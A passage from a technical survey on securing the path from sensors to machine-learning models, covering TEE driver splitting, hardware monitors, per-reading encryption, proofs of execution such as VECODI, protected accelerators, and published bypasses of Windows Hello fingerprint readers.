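*Fortress* (Yuhala, Ménétrey and colleagues, 2023) divides a driver between the two worlds. The driver handles I2S, a serial bus that carries digital audio from microphones. At start-up, trusted firmware reserves the I2S registers and DMA buffers for the Secure World. The firmware can take their addresses from a signed file that describes the hardware, so an attacker can't trick it into protecting the wrong addresses.

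The code that handles the audio runs in OP-TEE, while clock and power management stay in Linux. A trusted application receives the audio from the driver and encrypts or filters it before it leaves the TEE. For example, the application could recognise a spoken command and send the cloud the command instead of the recording.

About 67% of the driver's code ended up in the TEE, so the split kept only a third out of the TCB. Yuhala and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a larger driver by hand is difficult and error-prone. Leaving too much of the driver in Linux doesn't expose the audio, though, because the hardware blocks that code from reading the microphone.

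The researchers tested the design on an Nvidia Jetson board. Reading or writing a register took the same time in OP-TEE as in Linux, but passing the data on to the trusted application took about 113 times as long as the equivalent copy in Linux, and about 10,000 times as long when the researchers also flushed the processor's caches. Access checks and additional copying account for the extra time. The delay would recur for every buffer sent to a model that ran as a trusted application.

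Fortress mainly aims to protect privacy, and that goal affects where the driver can safely be split. Leaving clock management in Linux doesn't reveal a recording, but it could change the audio a model receives. The processor's clock sets the rate at which an I2S microphone delivers samples, so malware that altered the clock might shift the pitch of the whole recording without modifying any samples. Nobody has demonstrated this attack on Fortress, but it would resemble the change of settings in ConfuSense.

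### Leaving the driver in Linux

Fortress needs the optional TrustZone components, which many cheap chips lack. Han and Jang (2023), in *MyTEE*, list chips from six manufacturers that are missing some or all of them, including several for low-end phones and tablets. They built their own system on a Raspberry Pi 3, which uses one of these chips.

MyTEE makes up for the missing hardware with page tables, which translate the addresses in a program into locations in physical memory. Arm processors have a second set of these tables, intended for virtual machines, that the operating system doesn't control. Linux can't reach a location that has no entry in this second set. MyTEE removes the entries for the TEE's memory, and for a bus controller's registers when a trusted application needs the device.

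Page tables don't restrict DMA, so MyTEE also filters DMA requests. Linux describes each transfer in a control block with its source, destination and length. When Linux tries to start a transfer, MyTEE copies the control blocks into protected memory and works out which addresses the transfer would access. If all the addresses are permitted, MyTEE gives the DMA controller the copies, so malware can't edit a block after the check. Filtering added 8% to 17% to the time to set up a transfer.

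The driver stays in Linux. Han and Jang marked the few places where it uses protected registers or buffers, and the driver gets extra privileges only while it runs those lines. It also records each operation in a protected log. The trusted application later compares the log with its original request, and can reject the result if malware changed a command. The driver changes were small, at 96 lines for a USB keyboard and 159 for a TPM.

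Han and Jang tested those two devices and a display, but no sensor. The TPM is the closest comparison because it uses SPI, as many sensors do. Fetching a two-byte random number from it took 3.68 times as long with MyTEE as without it, although the slowdown was proportionally smaller for longer numbers.

An attacker could exploit a bug in the privileged part of a driver to program the DMA controller directly and bypass the filter. Han and Jang planned to catch this with a debugging feature of the processor, but the feature doesn't support the 32-bit mode their prototype runs in. For now, the protection depends on the privileged driver code having no exploitable bugs.

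### Moving most of the driver into the TEE

Much of a driver's code runs only at start-up or only serves ordinary applications, so LDR (Linux driver runtime) runs a slimmed-down version of the driver in the TEE. A full copy first starts normally in Linux. LDR then copies its state to the slimmed-down version and assigns the device to the Secure World. For the MMA8451, the slimmed-down driver needs 17 outside functions instead of 26, and OP-TEE can supply most of them. Across the six drivers that Yan and colleagues adapted, only seven functions still run in Linux, all related to clocks and delays.

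| Arrangement for the MMA8451 | Readings a second |
|---|---|
| The sensor's normal rate | 800 |
| Driver in the TEE, with every call sent to Linux | 406 |
| Driver in Linux, called from the TEE as in MyTEE | 610 |
| LDR | 800 |

The MyTEE figure is approximate. The test board couldn't run MyTEE's hypervisor, so the researchers left out the privilege changes and the log, and the full system would probably be slower.

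LDR added about 5,000 lines to the trusted code, an increase of 1.8%. This figure excludes the drivers, because each one runs in a sandbox that prevents it from accessing OP-TEE's memory. The sandbox protects the rest of the TEE from a faulty driver, but the driver can still corrupt the reading that passes through it. For a model that relies on the accelerometer, the accelerometer's driver is therefore part of the trusted code.

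For the camera test, Yan and colleagues moved the driver for the image processing unit into the TEE but left the image sensor's own driver in Linux. 720p video streamed 2.4% more slowly than normal. Malware in Linux could presumably still change the camera's exposure. The frames also went back to ordinary applications, which the researchers assumed some other system would protect.

The design also assumes that Linux is free of malware while it starts, because the TEE copies the driver's state from it. It reserves one of the board's four processor cores for interrupts from protected devices, and it doesn't defend against DMA attacks.

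*Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone* (2021) records how a driver communicates with a device and turns the recording into a template that code in the TEE can replay instead of running the driver. The replay program has only about 1,000 lines, but it captured just 2.1 camera frames a second on a Raspberry Pi 3. That might be fast enough to recognise a visitor at the door, but it is too slow for a car that must brake for pedestrians.

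### A monitor for very small chips

The smallest microcontrollers have neither TrustZone nor page tables. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, a small circuit for these chips that runs alongside the processor. At every clock cycle, VERSA checks which instruction the processor is executing, which memory address it is using, and whether an interrupt or a DMA transfer is under way. VERSA resets the chip if these signals break one of its rules.

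By default, no program can read the addresses where sensor data appears. A program needs permission from a trusted controller, such as a home gateway, and each permission is good for one run:

1. The gateway picks a challenge, a number higher than any it has used before. It then computes a token, HMAC(KDF(challenge, K), program), where K is a key it shares with the device and KDF is a function that turns K and the challenge into a one-time key.
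2. Protected code on the device computes the same value over the program in its memory. If the result matches the token, the monitor unlocks the sensor for that program.
3. The program runs from its first instruction to its last. Any interrupt, DMA transfer or jump into or out of the middle of the program resets the chip.
4. The program erases its working memory before it ends, and the monitor locks the sensor again.

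Start-up code also clears the memory after every reset. Otherwise, malware could interrupt the program before it finished and collect any data left behind.

The researchers verified the design in three stages. First, they used a model checker, a tool that examines every state a circuit can reach, to confirm that the monitor follows its rules. One of the rules is

G{(Read(sensor) ∧ ¬(PC ∈ program)) → reset}

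where G means "at all times" and PC is the address of the current instruction. In words, if anything reads the sensor while the processor is outside the authorised program, the chip resets. Second, a computer-checked proof showed that the rules together guarantee authorised and uninterrupted access, provided the processor behaves as its specification says. Third, a written proof showed that an attacker who could forge a token could also break VRASED, the group's earlier attestation system, which VERSA uses to check tokens. The automated checks took just under four hours.

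These proofs don't cover physical attacks on the device or bugs in the authorised program, which the gateway's owner has to find before approving it.

The prototype ran on an open-source version of the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller from Texas Instruments, implemented on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits designers can reconfigure. VERSA and VRASED together added 255 lookup tables (the basic logic blocks of an FPGA) and 50 registers, increases of 14% and 7%. Checking a token took 100 to 200 milliseconds at 10 MHz for each of three small programs. That limits the device to at most ten authorised runs a second, although a program can take many readings in one run.

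VERSA's main goal is confidentiality. Its rules stop malware from reading the sensor but not from changing how the sensor is connected. For example, many microcontroller pins can be either inputs or outputs, and malware could leave one in the wrong mode before the authorised program starts. The program should therefore set up the pins and the sensor itself, since no other software can interfere while it runs. Even then, the gateway doesn't get the evidence that proof of execution is meant to provide, that the program ran correctly.

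### Locking the sensor to one circuit

Access control works only if every permission is correct, and manufacturers have shipped chips with incorrect ones. SensorGuard-RV reduces this dependence by making each reading verifiable on its own. Noori and Shepherd considered a conventional design for their RISC-V processor, with a trusted driver and protected memory. It would have needed no cryptography, but the driver would have stayed in the TCB, and every memory region the reading passed through would have needed correct permissions.

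The prototype uses NEORV32, an open-source RISC-V processor, on an FPGA with an ADXL362 accelerometer. At startup, trusted firmware uses the processor's ordinary SPI controller to reset the accelerometer, check its identification registers, select a range of ±2 g and a rate of 100 measurements a second, and turn on measurement. The firmware then issues a command that hands control of the sensor to a dedicated circuit.

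A write-once switch makes the handover. It accepts the command only when the bus is idle, and it can't change back until the next hardware reset. The switch disconnects the ordinary controller's outputs, so software can no longer send the sensor commands. It also blocks the wire that carries the sensor's replies, because software could otherwise use the ordinary controller to read them while the dedicated circuit was reading the sensor.

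From then on, software can ask for a measurement but can't choose what the circuit does. The circuit always sends the same six bytes: a read command, a starting address and four dummy bytes. The sensor returns its x and y values while the dummy bytes are being sent. The circuit then extends each 12-bit value to 16 bits and joins the two. For example, if x is 256 and y is −3, the result is 0xFFFD0100.

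The prototype leaves out the z-axis so that the sample fits in one 32-bit processor register. A fall detector would normally need all three axes, so it would require a larger packet and changes to the processor interface.

### Encrypting each reading as it arrives

The circuit encrypts and tags the sample with Ascon-128a, an authenticated encryption algorithm for small devices from a family that the US standards agency NIST standardised in 2025. The algorithm needs a secret key and a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. SensorGuard-RV forms the nonce as

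N = E ‖ s

where E is a 96-bit random number that the hardware generates at each handover, and s is a 32-bit counter that goes up with every request. Software can't read or write E or the key. The packet contains s, the encrypted sample and the tag. It doesn't need to include E, because the hardware that decrypts the sample has its own copy.

Software copies the packet into memory with ordinary instructions. This is the untrusted part of the route, where malware may read, change, delay or delete packets.

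To recover the sample, a program loads the tag with four short instructions and then runs a new instruction, AUDEC, on the counter and the encrypted sample. AUDEC decrypts the sample inside the processor, checks the tag by recomputing it, and checks that the counter is higher than in the last accepted packet. The sample reaches a processor register only if both checks succeed.

If the tag is wrong, the instruction returns zero. Since zero is also a possible acceleration, the program has to check a separate status flag before it uses the result. Each attempt uses up the loaded tag, so a later call can't reuse it by accident. Programs without the processor's highest privilege level can't use AUDEC, even if they have a valid packet.

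Noori and Shepherd argue that these mechanisms depend on one another.

| Mechanism | Attack that would work without it |
|---|---|
| Blocking replies to the ordinary SPI controller | Software reads the raw measurement while the circuit encrypts it |
| Keeping the handover permanent until reset | Software changes the sensor's settings, and the circuit tags the misleading readings |
| Encrypting on arrival | Malware replaces the sample in memory before anything has tagged it |
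| Decrypting and checking in one instruction | Malware steals the key from memory, or changes the sample between the check and its use |
| Counter and random value | Malware replays an old packet from before or after the last reset |

The counter runs out after about 500 days at 100 requests a second, but in less than three days at the prototype's top speed. The device then needs a reset. Malware that can issue requests could use up the counter, but this would only deny service, which the design doesn't try to prevent.

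### Speed and cost

The processor runs at 100 MHz, so one cycle takes 10 nanoseconds. Noori and Shepherd timed one request from the moment the circuit accepted it.

| Stage | Cycles | Microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensor over SPI | 4,901 | 49.01 |
| Encrypting the sample and publishing the packet | 18 | 0.18 |
| Copying the packet and loading the tag | 255 | 2.55 |
| Decrypting and checking | 17 | 0.17 |
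| Total | 5,191 | 51.91 |

The two Ascon engines account for only 30 of these cycles, or 0.6%, so a faster cipher would make almost no difference. Most of the time goes on the bus transfer, which takes at least 46 microseconds for six bytes at about 1.04 million bits a second.

In a run of 10,000 consecutive requests, the protected system handled 19,015 a second, compared with 18,057 for the same processor reading the accelerometer through ordinary software. The protected system was 5% faster despite the added encryption because it reads the sensor differently. In the ordinary version, software sends each byte, waits for the transfer to finish and collects the reply. The protected system's dedicated circuit does this without involving the processor, which saves more time than the cryptography takes.

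A fairer test of the cryptography would compare the protected system with an identical circuit that didn't encrypt, but Noori and Shepherd didn't build one. A full protected request takes 5,259 cycles on average in continuous use, and the unencrypted circuit would still need at least 4,901 cycles for the SPI read, so protection slows requests by about 7% at most.

The time for a single reading is harder to compare because the two measurements cover different intervals. The ordinary version averaged 5,519 cycles, measured from before the software selects the sensor until the application has the finished sample. The protected system averaged 5,191 cycles, about 6% fewer, but its measurement starts later, once the hardware has accepted the request, and ends earlier, when AUDEC finishes. Noori and Shepherd say the difference isn't a true reduction in latency.

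The hardware cost is easier to see.

| | Ordinary system | SensorGuard-RV | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 1,954 | 5,104 | 161% |
| Registers | 1,517 | 3,751 | 147% |
| Estimated power | 118 mW | 368 mW | 212% |

The percentages are large partly because NEORV32 is small. The two Ascon engines account for about 95% of the extra lookup tables, while the switch, the dedicated circuit and the packet registers together use 168. Noori and Shepherd also tested a slower engine that takes 27 cycles instead of 15 but uses 37% fewer lookup tables. Using it for both encryption and decryption would add only 24 cycles to each reading, so it looks like the better choice for a cheap sensor device.

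Tripling the power would be a serious problem for a medical patch that runs on a small battery. But the figures are estimates from design software, not measurements of the board, and an FPGA usually uses more power than a custom chip with the same function. The figures may also overstate the added power at normal sampling rates, because at 100 readings a second the Ascon engines work for only 30 of every million cycles.

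The FPGA tests confirmed that the processor rejects packets with altered or missing tags and then accepts the next valid one. Noori and Shepherd report no replay test on the hardware, and their design, unlike VERSA's monitor, is not formally verified.

### Where the protection ends

The design has to trust the set-up firmware as well as the accelerometer and its wiring. If the firmware selects the wrong range or leaves the sensor's self-test switched on, the mistake cannot be corrected after the handover until the next reset.

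The lock also prevents software from restoring lost settings without a reset, because SensorGuard-RV's circuit can only read the x and y values. For the same reason, software can't follow Erba and colleagues' recommendation to read the settings back, and the packets don't include them either.

The encryption may be unnecessary. The circuit that encrypts the sample and the instruction that decrypts it are on the same chip, so a designer could connect them with a private wire and avoid nearly all the added logic. Encryption is more flexible, because packets can wait in ordinary memory and cross a shared bus. But the measurements compare SensorGuard-RV only with an unprotected system, not with a private wire or a TEE, so they can't show whether that flexibility justifies the overhead.

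For machine learning, the most important limit of SensorGuard-RV is that verified samples lose their tags when the program stores them in memory. The program has to store them before the model can run, because SensorGuard-RV delivers one verified sample to a register and a model needs many. At 100 measurements a second, a two-second window contains 200 samples, or 800 bytes, while the processor's registers together hold at most 128 bytes.

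Protecting the samples also requires access control. The processor's memory protection can keep out less privileged software, but restricting DMA would require a separate unit. The prototype disables DMA instead. Noori and Shepherd assume that the program receiving the samples runs as written. SensorGuard-RV doesn't attest that program, so a remote verifier can't tell whether it passed the samples to the model or replaced them with fabricated ones.

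## Prototypes that prove a model ran on data captured from the sensor

Suppose a car reports "pedestrian detected", and a remote verifier wants evidence that a particular model produced this result from a picture the camera had just taken. SensorGuard-RV can't supply it, because it protects the reading but doesn't attest the program that uses it. Attesting the program is the larger part of the task, but the verifier also needs to know how the sensor was set up.

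### Signing the settings with the reading

Some GPS receivers have a simulation mode, in which they report locations other than their own. A signature over the simulated coordinates would still verify. Liu and colleagues used this example in 2012 to argue that a signature should cover the sensor's configuration as well as its reading. They called the combination a sensor attestation.

Their programming interface returns each reading with every setting that affects its meaning, and one signature covers both. For GPS, this includes a field for the quality of the location fix, which can have the value "simulation". For a camera, it includes the exposure, flash and white balance. Wi-Fi scans, which phones use to estimate their location from nearby access points, come with the list of channels the radio listened on. A scan of a single channel misses most access points, so a signed list of the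 few it found could be misleading. The researchers considered a separate signed request for the settings, but rejected it because software might then receive a reading without them.

The verifier checks the signature, then uses ordinary remote attestation to check the software that produced the reading.

One version of the prototype ran in TrustZone on an ARM board, with a GPS receiver attached through a UART, a simple serial link. The board had no way to reserve the UART for the Secure World, so malware in the Normal World could still reach its control registers. Liu and colleagues therefore made the protected code keep checking the UART until it had a complete reading, and the Normal World couldn't run in the meantime. This approach also requires the protected code to reset the device first, because malware may already have changed the settings. Signing a 48-byte reading took about 46 milliseconds,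 with an unoptimised RSA program and part of the processor's cache switched off.

The same work also put simple decisions inside the protected environment. An application can encrypt a secret together with a short script, and the protected code releases the secret only if the current GPS reading satisfies the script. The work used this to unlock an encrypted disk only at approved locations. Malware can't swap the location between the reading and the decision, because both happen in protected software. Doing the same with a neural network is harder, since the inference library alone can have tens of thousands of lines of code.

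### Proof that a program ran

Ordinary attestation shows which code is in memory. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* that this code may never run, or may stop halfway. Malware can also run an altered version of the code and restore the original before the check. An earlier system, SMART, measured a program and then jumped to its first instruction, which showed only that the program had started.

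Their own system runs the program first and attests it afterwards. The 2019 paper calls it VAPE, but the researchers renamed it APEX for its 2020 publication. It adds a small circuit to a microcontroller of the MSP430 class, the same kind of chip that VERSA protects. The circuit controls a one-bit flag called EXEC, which no software can write to. The flag is 1 only if three conditions hold:

- The program ran from its first instruction to its last without interruption.
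- Nothing changed the program or its output between the run and the attestation.
- During the run, no other software and no DMA transfer changed the device's data memory.

Protected code then computes, in simplified form,

proof = HMAC(k, EXEC ‖ output ‖ program)

where k is a one-time key derived from the device's secret key and the verifier's challenge. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that the proof is unforgeable as long as the hardware controls EXEC correctly, because the attestation system already prevents software from falsifying the memory it measures.

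For example, a program reads a thermometer and writes 23.5 to its output. If malware changes the output to 18.0 after the run, the circuit sets EXEC to 0, and the protected code computes the HMAC over 0 and 18.0. The verifier, who received 18.0, computes its own HMAC over 1 and 18.0. The two HMACs differ, so the verifier rejects the reading.

As with VERSA, the researchers checked the circuit against its formal rules with a model checker. They then proved that these rules, combined with VRASED's guarantees, make it infeasible to forge a proof of execution. The circuit increased the chip's lookup tables by about 12% and its registers by about 2%.

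The verification doesn't cover the attested program. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that APEX by default gives no protection against control-flow attacks, in which an attacker exploits a bug to make a program execute its own instructions in the wrong order. Suppose a sensor driver trusts a length field that arrives over the bus, as the drivers in the TPM Genie study did. A malicious device on the bus could exploit this to make the program skip a step and still reach its last instruction, and the proof would be valid. *Tiny-CFA* builds control-flow attestation on top of APEX, so the verifier also learns which path the program took. The verifier then has to know which paths are legitimate, and even a modest program can have a huge number of them.

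De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues aim to build sensors that "cannot lie" even if an attacker controls all the software. Their design achieves this between the microcontroller's input and the signed output, but the chip still has to accept whatever arrives at its pins. It also has too little memory for most models. Chips of this class can address about 64 kilobytes, and even the small image classifier in the next prototype needs 76.

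### One program for capture and inference

Kiri and colleagues built VECODI for somewhat larger microcontrollers with TrustZone-M. On their board, the Secure World holds the device's signing key but has only 64 kilobytes of working memory, too little to run the whole model.

VECODI instead keeps the program and model in ordinary memory, and locks that memory whenever the program isn't running. The program is a single file that contains the sensor driver, the inference library and the code that connects them. One inference works as follows:

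1. The Secure World hashes the program and model and compares the result with a value stored when the provider installed them. It then marks their memory Secure, which locks out ordinary software, and decrypts any part of the model that the provider wants to keep secret.
2. A request arrives, signed by a user whom the model's provider has authorised. The Secure World checks the signature, a counter and the number of runs the user has left.
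3. The Secure World turns off interrupts, marks the program's memory Non-Secure and starts the program.
4. The program reads the sensor, immediately runs the model on what it read, and returns to the Secure World.
5. The Secure World erases the program's temporary working memory, locks the program and model again, and signs the result.

Malware in the Normal World has access to Non-Secure memory, but it can't execute until the program in step 3 finishes, because the chip has only one core and interrupts are off. The program runs without access to the Secure World, so a bug in the driver or the library can't expose the signing key.

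Protection against DMA is less certain, because a transfer that malware has already started can continue without the processor. The design assumes a controller that restricts which memory DMA can reach, and the board has one. But the published argument covers only memory marked Secure, and the program's memory is marked Non-Secure during the run. In the reported security tests, the hardware blocked direct reads and writes from ordinary code, but the tests didn't include DMA transfers.

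The signature covers six items.

| Signed item | Substitution it reveals |
|---|---|
| The program | A driver that invents a picture, or altered inference code |
| The identity of the model | A different or retrained model |
| The input parameters, such as preprocessing options | Changed options |
| The output | An altered label |
| The counter | An old result presented again |
| The provider's public key | A program and model that someone else installed |

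The program reads the picture from the sensor and uses it during the run, but the picture isn't in the table, so a verifier who knows the program can check the result without seeing the picture. A camera in someone's home could therefore prove that the expected model had detected a fall, without sending any video. The drawback is that the verifier can't look at the picture to see whether the model was right.

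The counter also doesn't guarantee that a result is fresh. It goes up predictably, so an attacker who has the authorised user's key could run the next inference early, while the road is empty, and hold back the result until the verifier expects that number. The threat model includes attackers who have compromised the user. A random number chosen by the verifier would prevent this attack, and it could be included in the input parameters, which the signature already covers.

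### What the measurements include

The board has an Arm Cortex-M33 processor running at 110 MHz. The model is a small version of ResNet, a common type of image classifier.

| | VECODI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One inference, with the picture stored in flash memory | 1,161.76 ms | 1,160.93 ms |
| One inference, with the picture from a camera | 1,428.42 ms | 1,427.57 ms |
| Code in the Secure World | 1,523 lines | 34,865 lines |

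The reported overhead of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, averaged over 100 runs, comes from the first row. The program read a stored picture, so the run didn't test sensor capture. The all-Secure design didn't fit on the board, so Kiri and colleagues compared VECODI with a version of that design running in the Normal World, where it had enough memory but no protection.

Signing the result takes another 230 milliseconds. The overhead figure excludes this time because the comparison system would also have to sign its results. An inference takes about 20% longer with the signature than without it. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 16 metres during one inference on this board and another 3 while the board signs the result. The car can brake before the signature is ready, because only the remote verifier needs it.

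The number of trusted lines also depends on the claim. VECODI adds 1,523 lines to the Secure World, and that number stays the same if the provider changes the sensor driver or the model. A bug elsewhere in the program can't reach the signing key, which is an improvement. But a bug in the driver or the inference library can still produce a wrong label, which the Secure World will sign. Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that VECODI can't guarantee a correct inference in that case. The driver and library therefore remain in the trusted computing base for the claim that the label is the model's output for the picture.

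Turning off interrupts for more than a second seriously restricts a device with other work to do, and it rules out sensors that use interrupts to signal new data. Kiri and colleagues suggest using an existing method that allows interrupts but makes the program and the table of interrupt handlers read-only, with a hash of the table in the proof. They also suggest collecting several readings in one run and signing all the results together. With ten inferences per run, the signature would add only 23 milliseconds to each.

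### Where the proof begins

According to Kiri and colleagues, a valid proof guarantees that the program obtained its input "without being tampered with". This is true only from the microcontroller's port onwards, because the signature shows that the expected driver read the port, but not what was connected to it.

In the camera demonstration, pictures reached the board over a UART, as the GPS readings did in the 2012 prototype. The link had no authentication. Anyone who unplugged the camera and connected a laptop could send a picture of an empty road in the same format. The driver would read it, the model would find no pedestrian, and the Secure World would produce a valid signature. VECODI's threat model excludes physical attacks, so this attack doesn't contradict its security claims.

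The demonstration consisted of ten inferences in a row, each about 267 milliseconds slower than with a stored picture. The extra time is probably the transfer itself, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 bytes and takes almost exactly that long to send at 115,200 bits a second, a common UART speed. The protection added 0.85 milliseconds, about the same as before.

As with VERSA, the attested program has to set up the sensor from scratch every time, in case malware has changed the camera's settings.

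With a protected bus, the proof would start at the sensor instead of the port. The camera would tag each picture, and the attested program would check the tag before running the model. The program could keep the camera's key in the same encrypted storage as the secret part of the model. A verifier who recognised the program's hash would know that the program checked tags, and the proof of execution would show that the check ran. The check, which VECODI's demonstration doesn't include, should add little to an inference that takes over a second, because a picture of 3,072 bytes contains 192 AES blocks.

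### Attesting inputs that the verifier already has

*EXIA*, presented by Huang, Kao and colleagues in February 2026, attests the inputs themselves. It protects programs that users run in TEEs on cloud servers they don't fully trust. Each time the server passes an input to the program, code running at a higher privilege level first adds the input to a running hash, much as a TPM does with measurements. Users know which inputs they sent, so they can compute the expected final hash. If the server changes, drops, adds or reorders an input, the actual hash won't match.

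This reveals attacks that a plain proof of execution would miss. An attacker who exploits a memory bug must first give the program unexpected data, and EXIA records that data before the program can process it. If all the inputs match, any remaining failure comes from a bug that the user's own data triggered. Huang and colleagues consider that a reliability problem rather than a security one.

Inference slowed by 1.15% to 18.30% with LeNet-5, a very small image classifier, and by 0.53% to 2.58% with the larger AlexNet, depending on how many inputs the program processed at a time.

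The current version works only if the verifier already knows the inputs. That suits someone who trains a model on a public dataset or sends their own data to a server, but it doesn't suit a camera, because the verifier has no independent copy of the picture. The device could send the picture, which would reduce privacy, but a matching hash would then show only that the model had processed that picture, not that it came from the camera.

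A sensor that signs its readings could supply the missing reference. The sensor would sign a hash of each picture, the attested program would report a hash of the picture it processed, and the verifier would compare the two without seeing the picture. A thermometer would have to mix a secret random value into the hash, because otherwise anyone could hash every plausible temperature and find the match.

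### Putting the model inside the sensor

*Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) proposes putting the sensor and model in one sealed module that gives the rest of the device only the results. This would remove most of the path between sensor and model. The simplest example is a person detector with two pins for power and a third whose voltage goes high while someone is in view. A module that recognises spoken commands might report them over I2C.

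The proposed module is mainly meant to protect privacy. On an ordinary device, the camera's pictures are stored in memory that much of the other software can read, so an auditor has to examine all of that software to rule out spying. With the module, the auditor would only have to examine the module itself. It would have no network connection, and its manufacturer couldn't update its software after sale. Warden and colleagues mention Qualcomm and Bosch products that come close to the idea, but they only propose a design and report no security tests.

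The module removes some points of attack on the input. Because the picture never leaves the module, neither malware on the main processor nor an interposer on the board can replace it. But the result still travels along a wire, and it is much easier to fake than a picture. Connecting the person detector's output pin to the power supply would make it report a person permanently, and forging a result on I2C takes a few bytes.

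The module would therefore need the same tags and counters as any other sensor, although it would only have to tag a short result. It would also need a certificate that identifies both the model and the hardware. The proposal includes a data sheet that describes the model, but it doesn't show which model is inside a particular unit. With VECODI, a remote verifier can at least compare the program's hash with a known value.

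Buyers would also depend more heavily on the manufacturer. If the detector misses someone, buyers can't retrieve the picture to find out why. The ban on updates prevents an attacker from installing a malicious model, but it also prevents the manufacturer from fixing a vulnerability or a model that has become less accurate as conditions change. Warden and colleagues accept this drawback to preserve the privacy guarantee. They also discuss letting customers load new model parameters, so that a farm could detect rodents instead of people, for example, but would prefer the parameters to be loaded during manufacture.

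The extra processor costs money and, at least at first, uses more power. One model also has to work in many products. A person detector trained on pictures taken from eye level might fail on a ceiling, where the camera mostly captures the tops of heads, and its wrong outputs would still carry valid tags.

### Accelerators in the trusted path

Phones and cars usually run large models on a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU). Malware that controls this accelerator can return any label, however well the device protects the picture. Most accelerators also use DMA and need large proprietary drivers, which are hard to fit into a TEE.

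*SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) describes a protected path from the sensor to a GPU. TrustZone blocks the ordinary operating system from accessing either device, and drivers in the TEE read the sensor. Inference code that computes on the picture's values also runs in the TEE, while code that uses only the picture's size and format runs outside it. Code in the TEE checks that the outside code is unmodified. Only about 1,000 of the inference framework's 232,000 lines run in the TEE.

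Inference took three to five times as long as on an unprotected GPU but was still 16 to 172 times faster than without acceleration. Most of the delay came from switching in and out of the TEE and from encrypting data that didn't fit inside it. The prototype only simulated protected access to the GPU, because the GPU's driver wasn't fully open source.

Two details of SecDeep weaken its evidence about the input and the model. It encrypts data stored outside the TEE with AES-CTR, which, as in CSE 2.0, can't detect changes on its own. The prototype also identifies the model by its MD5 hash, so a dishonest supplier could construct two models with the same hash, submit the harmless one for approval, and later replace it with the harmful one.

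*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim et al., 2025) instead puts the accelerator's software in a protected virtual machine. It uses a commercial chip with an NPU and leaves the manufacturer's driver unmodified. A small hypervisor gives the virtual machine sole use of the NPU and blocks other devices from reaching its memory by DMA. The hypervisor also resets the NPU between users so that nothing remains from the previous one.

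At first, some models ran much more slowly. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the main processor, which has to leave the protected virtual machine and return. Moon and colleagues rearranged the calculations so that unsupported operations ran together. This cut the number of exits from 13 to 2 for one object detector and reduced the slowdown from 34% to 3% for part of a text-generating model.

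| | SecDeep | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | GPU, with simulated protection | NPU |
| Software inside the protected environment | About 1,000 lines, plus the TEE's operating system | A 17.4 MB image, including Linux and the NPU driver |
| Inference time compared with an unprotected accelerator | 3 to 5 times as long | From 1.4% shorter to 6.1% longer |
| Source of the input | The sensor, through drivers in the TEE | Ordinary software |

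ASGARD shows that protecting an accelerator doesn't have to make it slow, but it is designed to keep the model secret. Its input images come from the ordinary operating system, so malware there can submit any image. To attest the input as well, the protected virtual machine would need sole control of the camera's receiver and its DMA transfers.

VECODI's measurements did not use an accelerator. Its program could probably use one, because it runs in the Normal World, which usually controls the accelerators on small chips. It would have to reset the accelerator at the start of every run, as ASGARD's hypervisor does, in case malware had left commands or altered model data there.

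## What happened in deployed products

The prototypes ran on boards that their designers controlled. In a product, one company may make the sensor and another the operating system, while a third assembles the device and decides which protections to turn on. Researchers have broken commercially sold fingerprint readers, face recognition systems and cameras that sign their images, and their reports explain how each failure arose.

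Such reports can't show how common the failures are. Researchers choose products where they expect to find flaws, and attacks that don't work are seldom published.

### How Windows checks a fingerprint reader

Windows Hello is Microsoft's system for signing in to a PC with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. Many laptops use it with a match-on-chip fingerprint reader, which has its own processor and memory. The reader stores a template of each enrolled finger, compares every new scan with the templates, and reports to Windows which enrolled identity matched. The templates never leave the reader, so malware in Windows can't steal them.

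This is close to the sealed module that Warden and colleagues proposed, and it has the same weakness, since the result is short and easy to fake. Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs* explains that matching on the chip doesn't stop a malicious device from impersonating the fingerprint reader and reporting a match, or from replaying an earlier match.

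Microsoft created the Secure Device Connection Protocol (SDCP) to prevent this. According to Malwarebytes' *Windows Hello fingerprint authentication can be bypassed on popular laptops* (2023), SDCP should let the laptop establish that it is talking to a trusted reader, that nobody has compromised the reader, and that the reader's messages are authentic and fresh. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes a connection of this kind:

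1. The manufacturer embeds a certificate in the reader.
2. A part of Windows that a hypervisor isolates from the rest checks the certificate and uses it to set up a secure session with the reader.
3. The reader uses that session for enrolling fingers and reporting matches.
4. After a match, the isolated software authorises the use of the user's sign-in keys, over a separate secure channel to the TPM.

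The sequence resembles an SPDM session. Without the protection in the second and third steps, an attacker who can forge one short message can sign in as the user.

### Three laptops tested in 2023

In 2023, Microsoft's offensive security team asked Blackwing Intelligence to evaluate the three leading makes of laptop fingerprint reader. Blackwing bypassed all three. Each attack required physical access to a laptop on which a user had already set up fingerprint sign-in.

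| Laptop | Reader | SDCP | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface Pro X | ELAN | Not in use | Connect a USB device that imitates the reader |
| Lenovo ThinkPad T14 | Synaptics | Off | Break the substitute encryption, then enrol the attacker's finger under the user's ID |
| Dell Inspiron 15 | Goodix | On in Windows, absent in Linux | Enrol the attacker's finger through Linux, then alter a configuration packet |

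The Surface, whose fingerprint reader is in a detachable keyboard, was the easiest to bypass. In *Windows Hello Fingerprint Authentication Bypassed on Popular Laptops*, Kovacs describes an attacker who unplugs the keyboard and connects a USB device that reports an authorised user signing in. The genuine reader sent its identifiers unencrypted and without authentication, so imitating it required no secret. Microsoft had designed a protocol to prevent this imitation, but its own keyboard didn't use it. The I2C accelerometer has much the same weakness, because any chip can answer to address 0x53.

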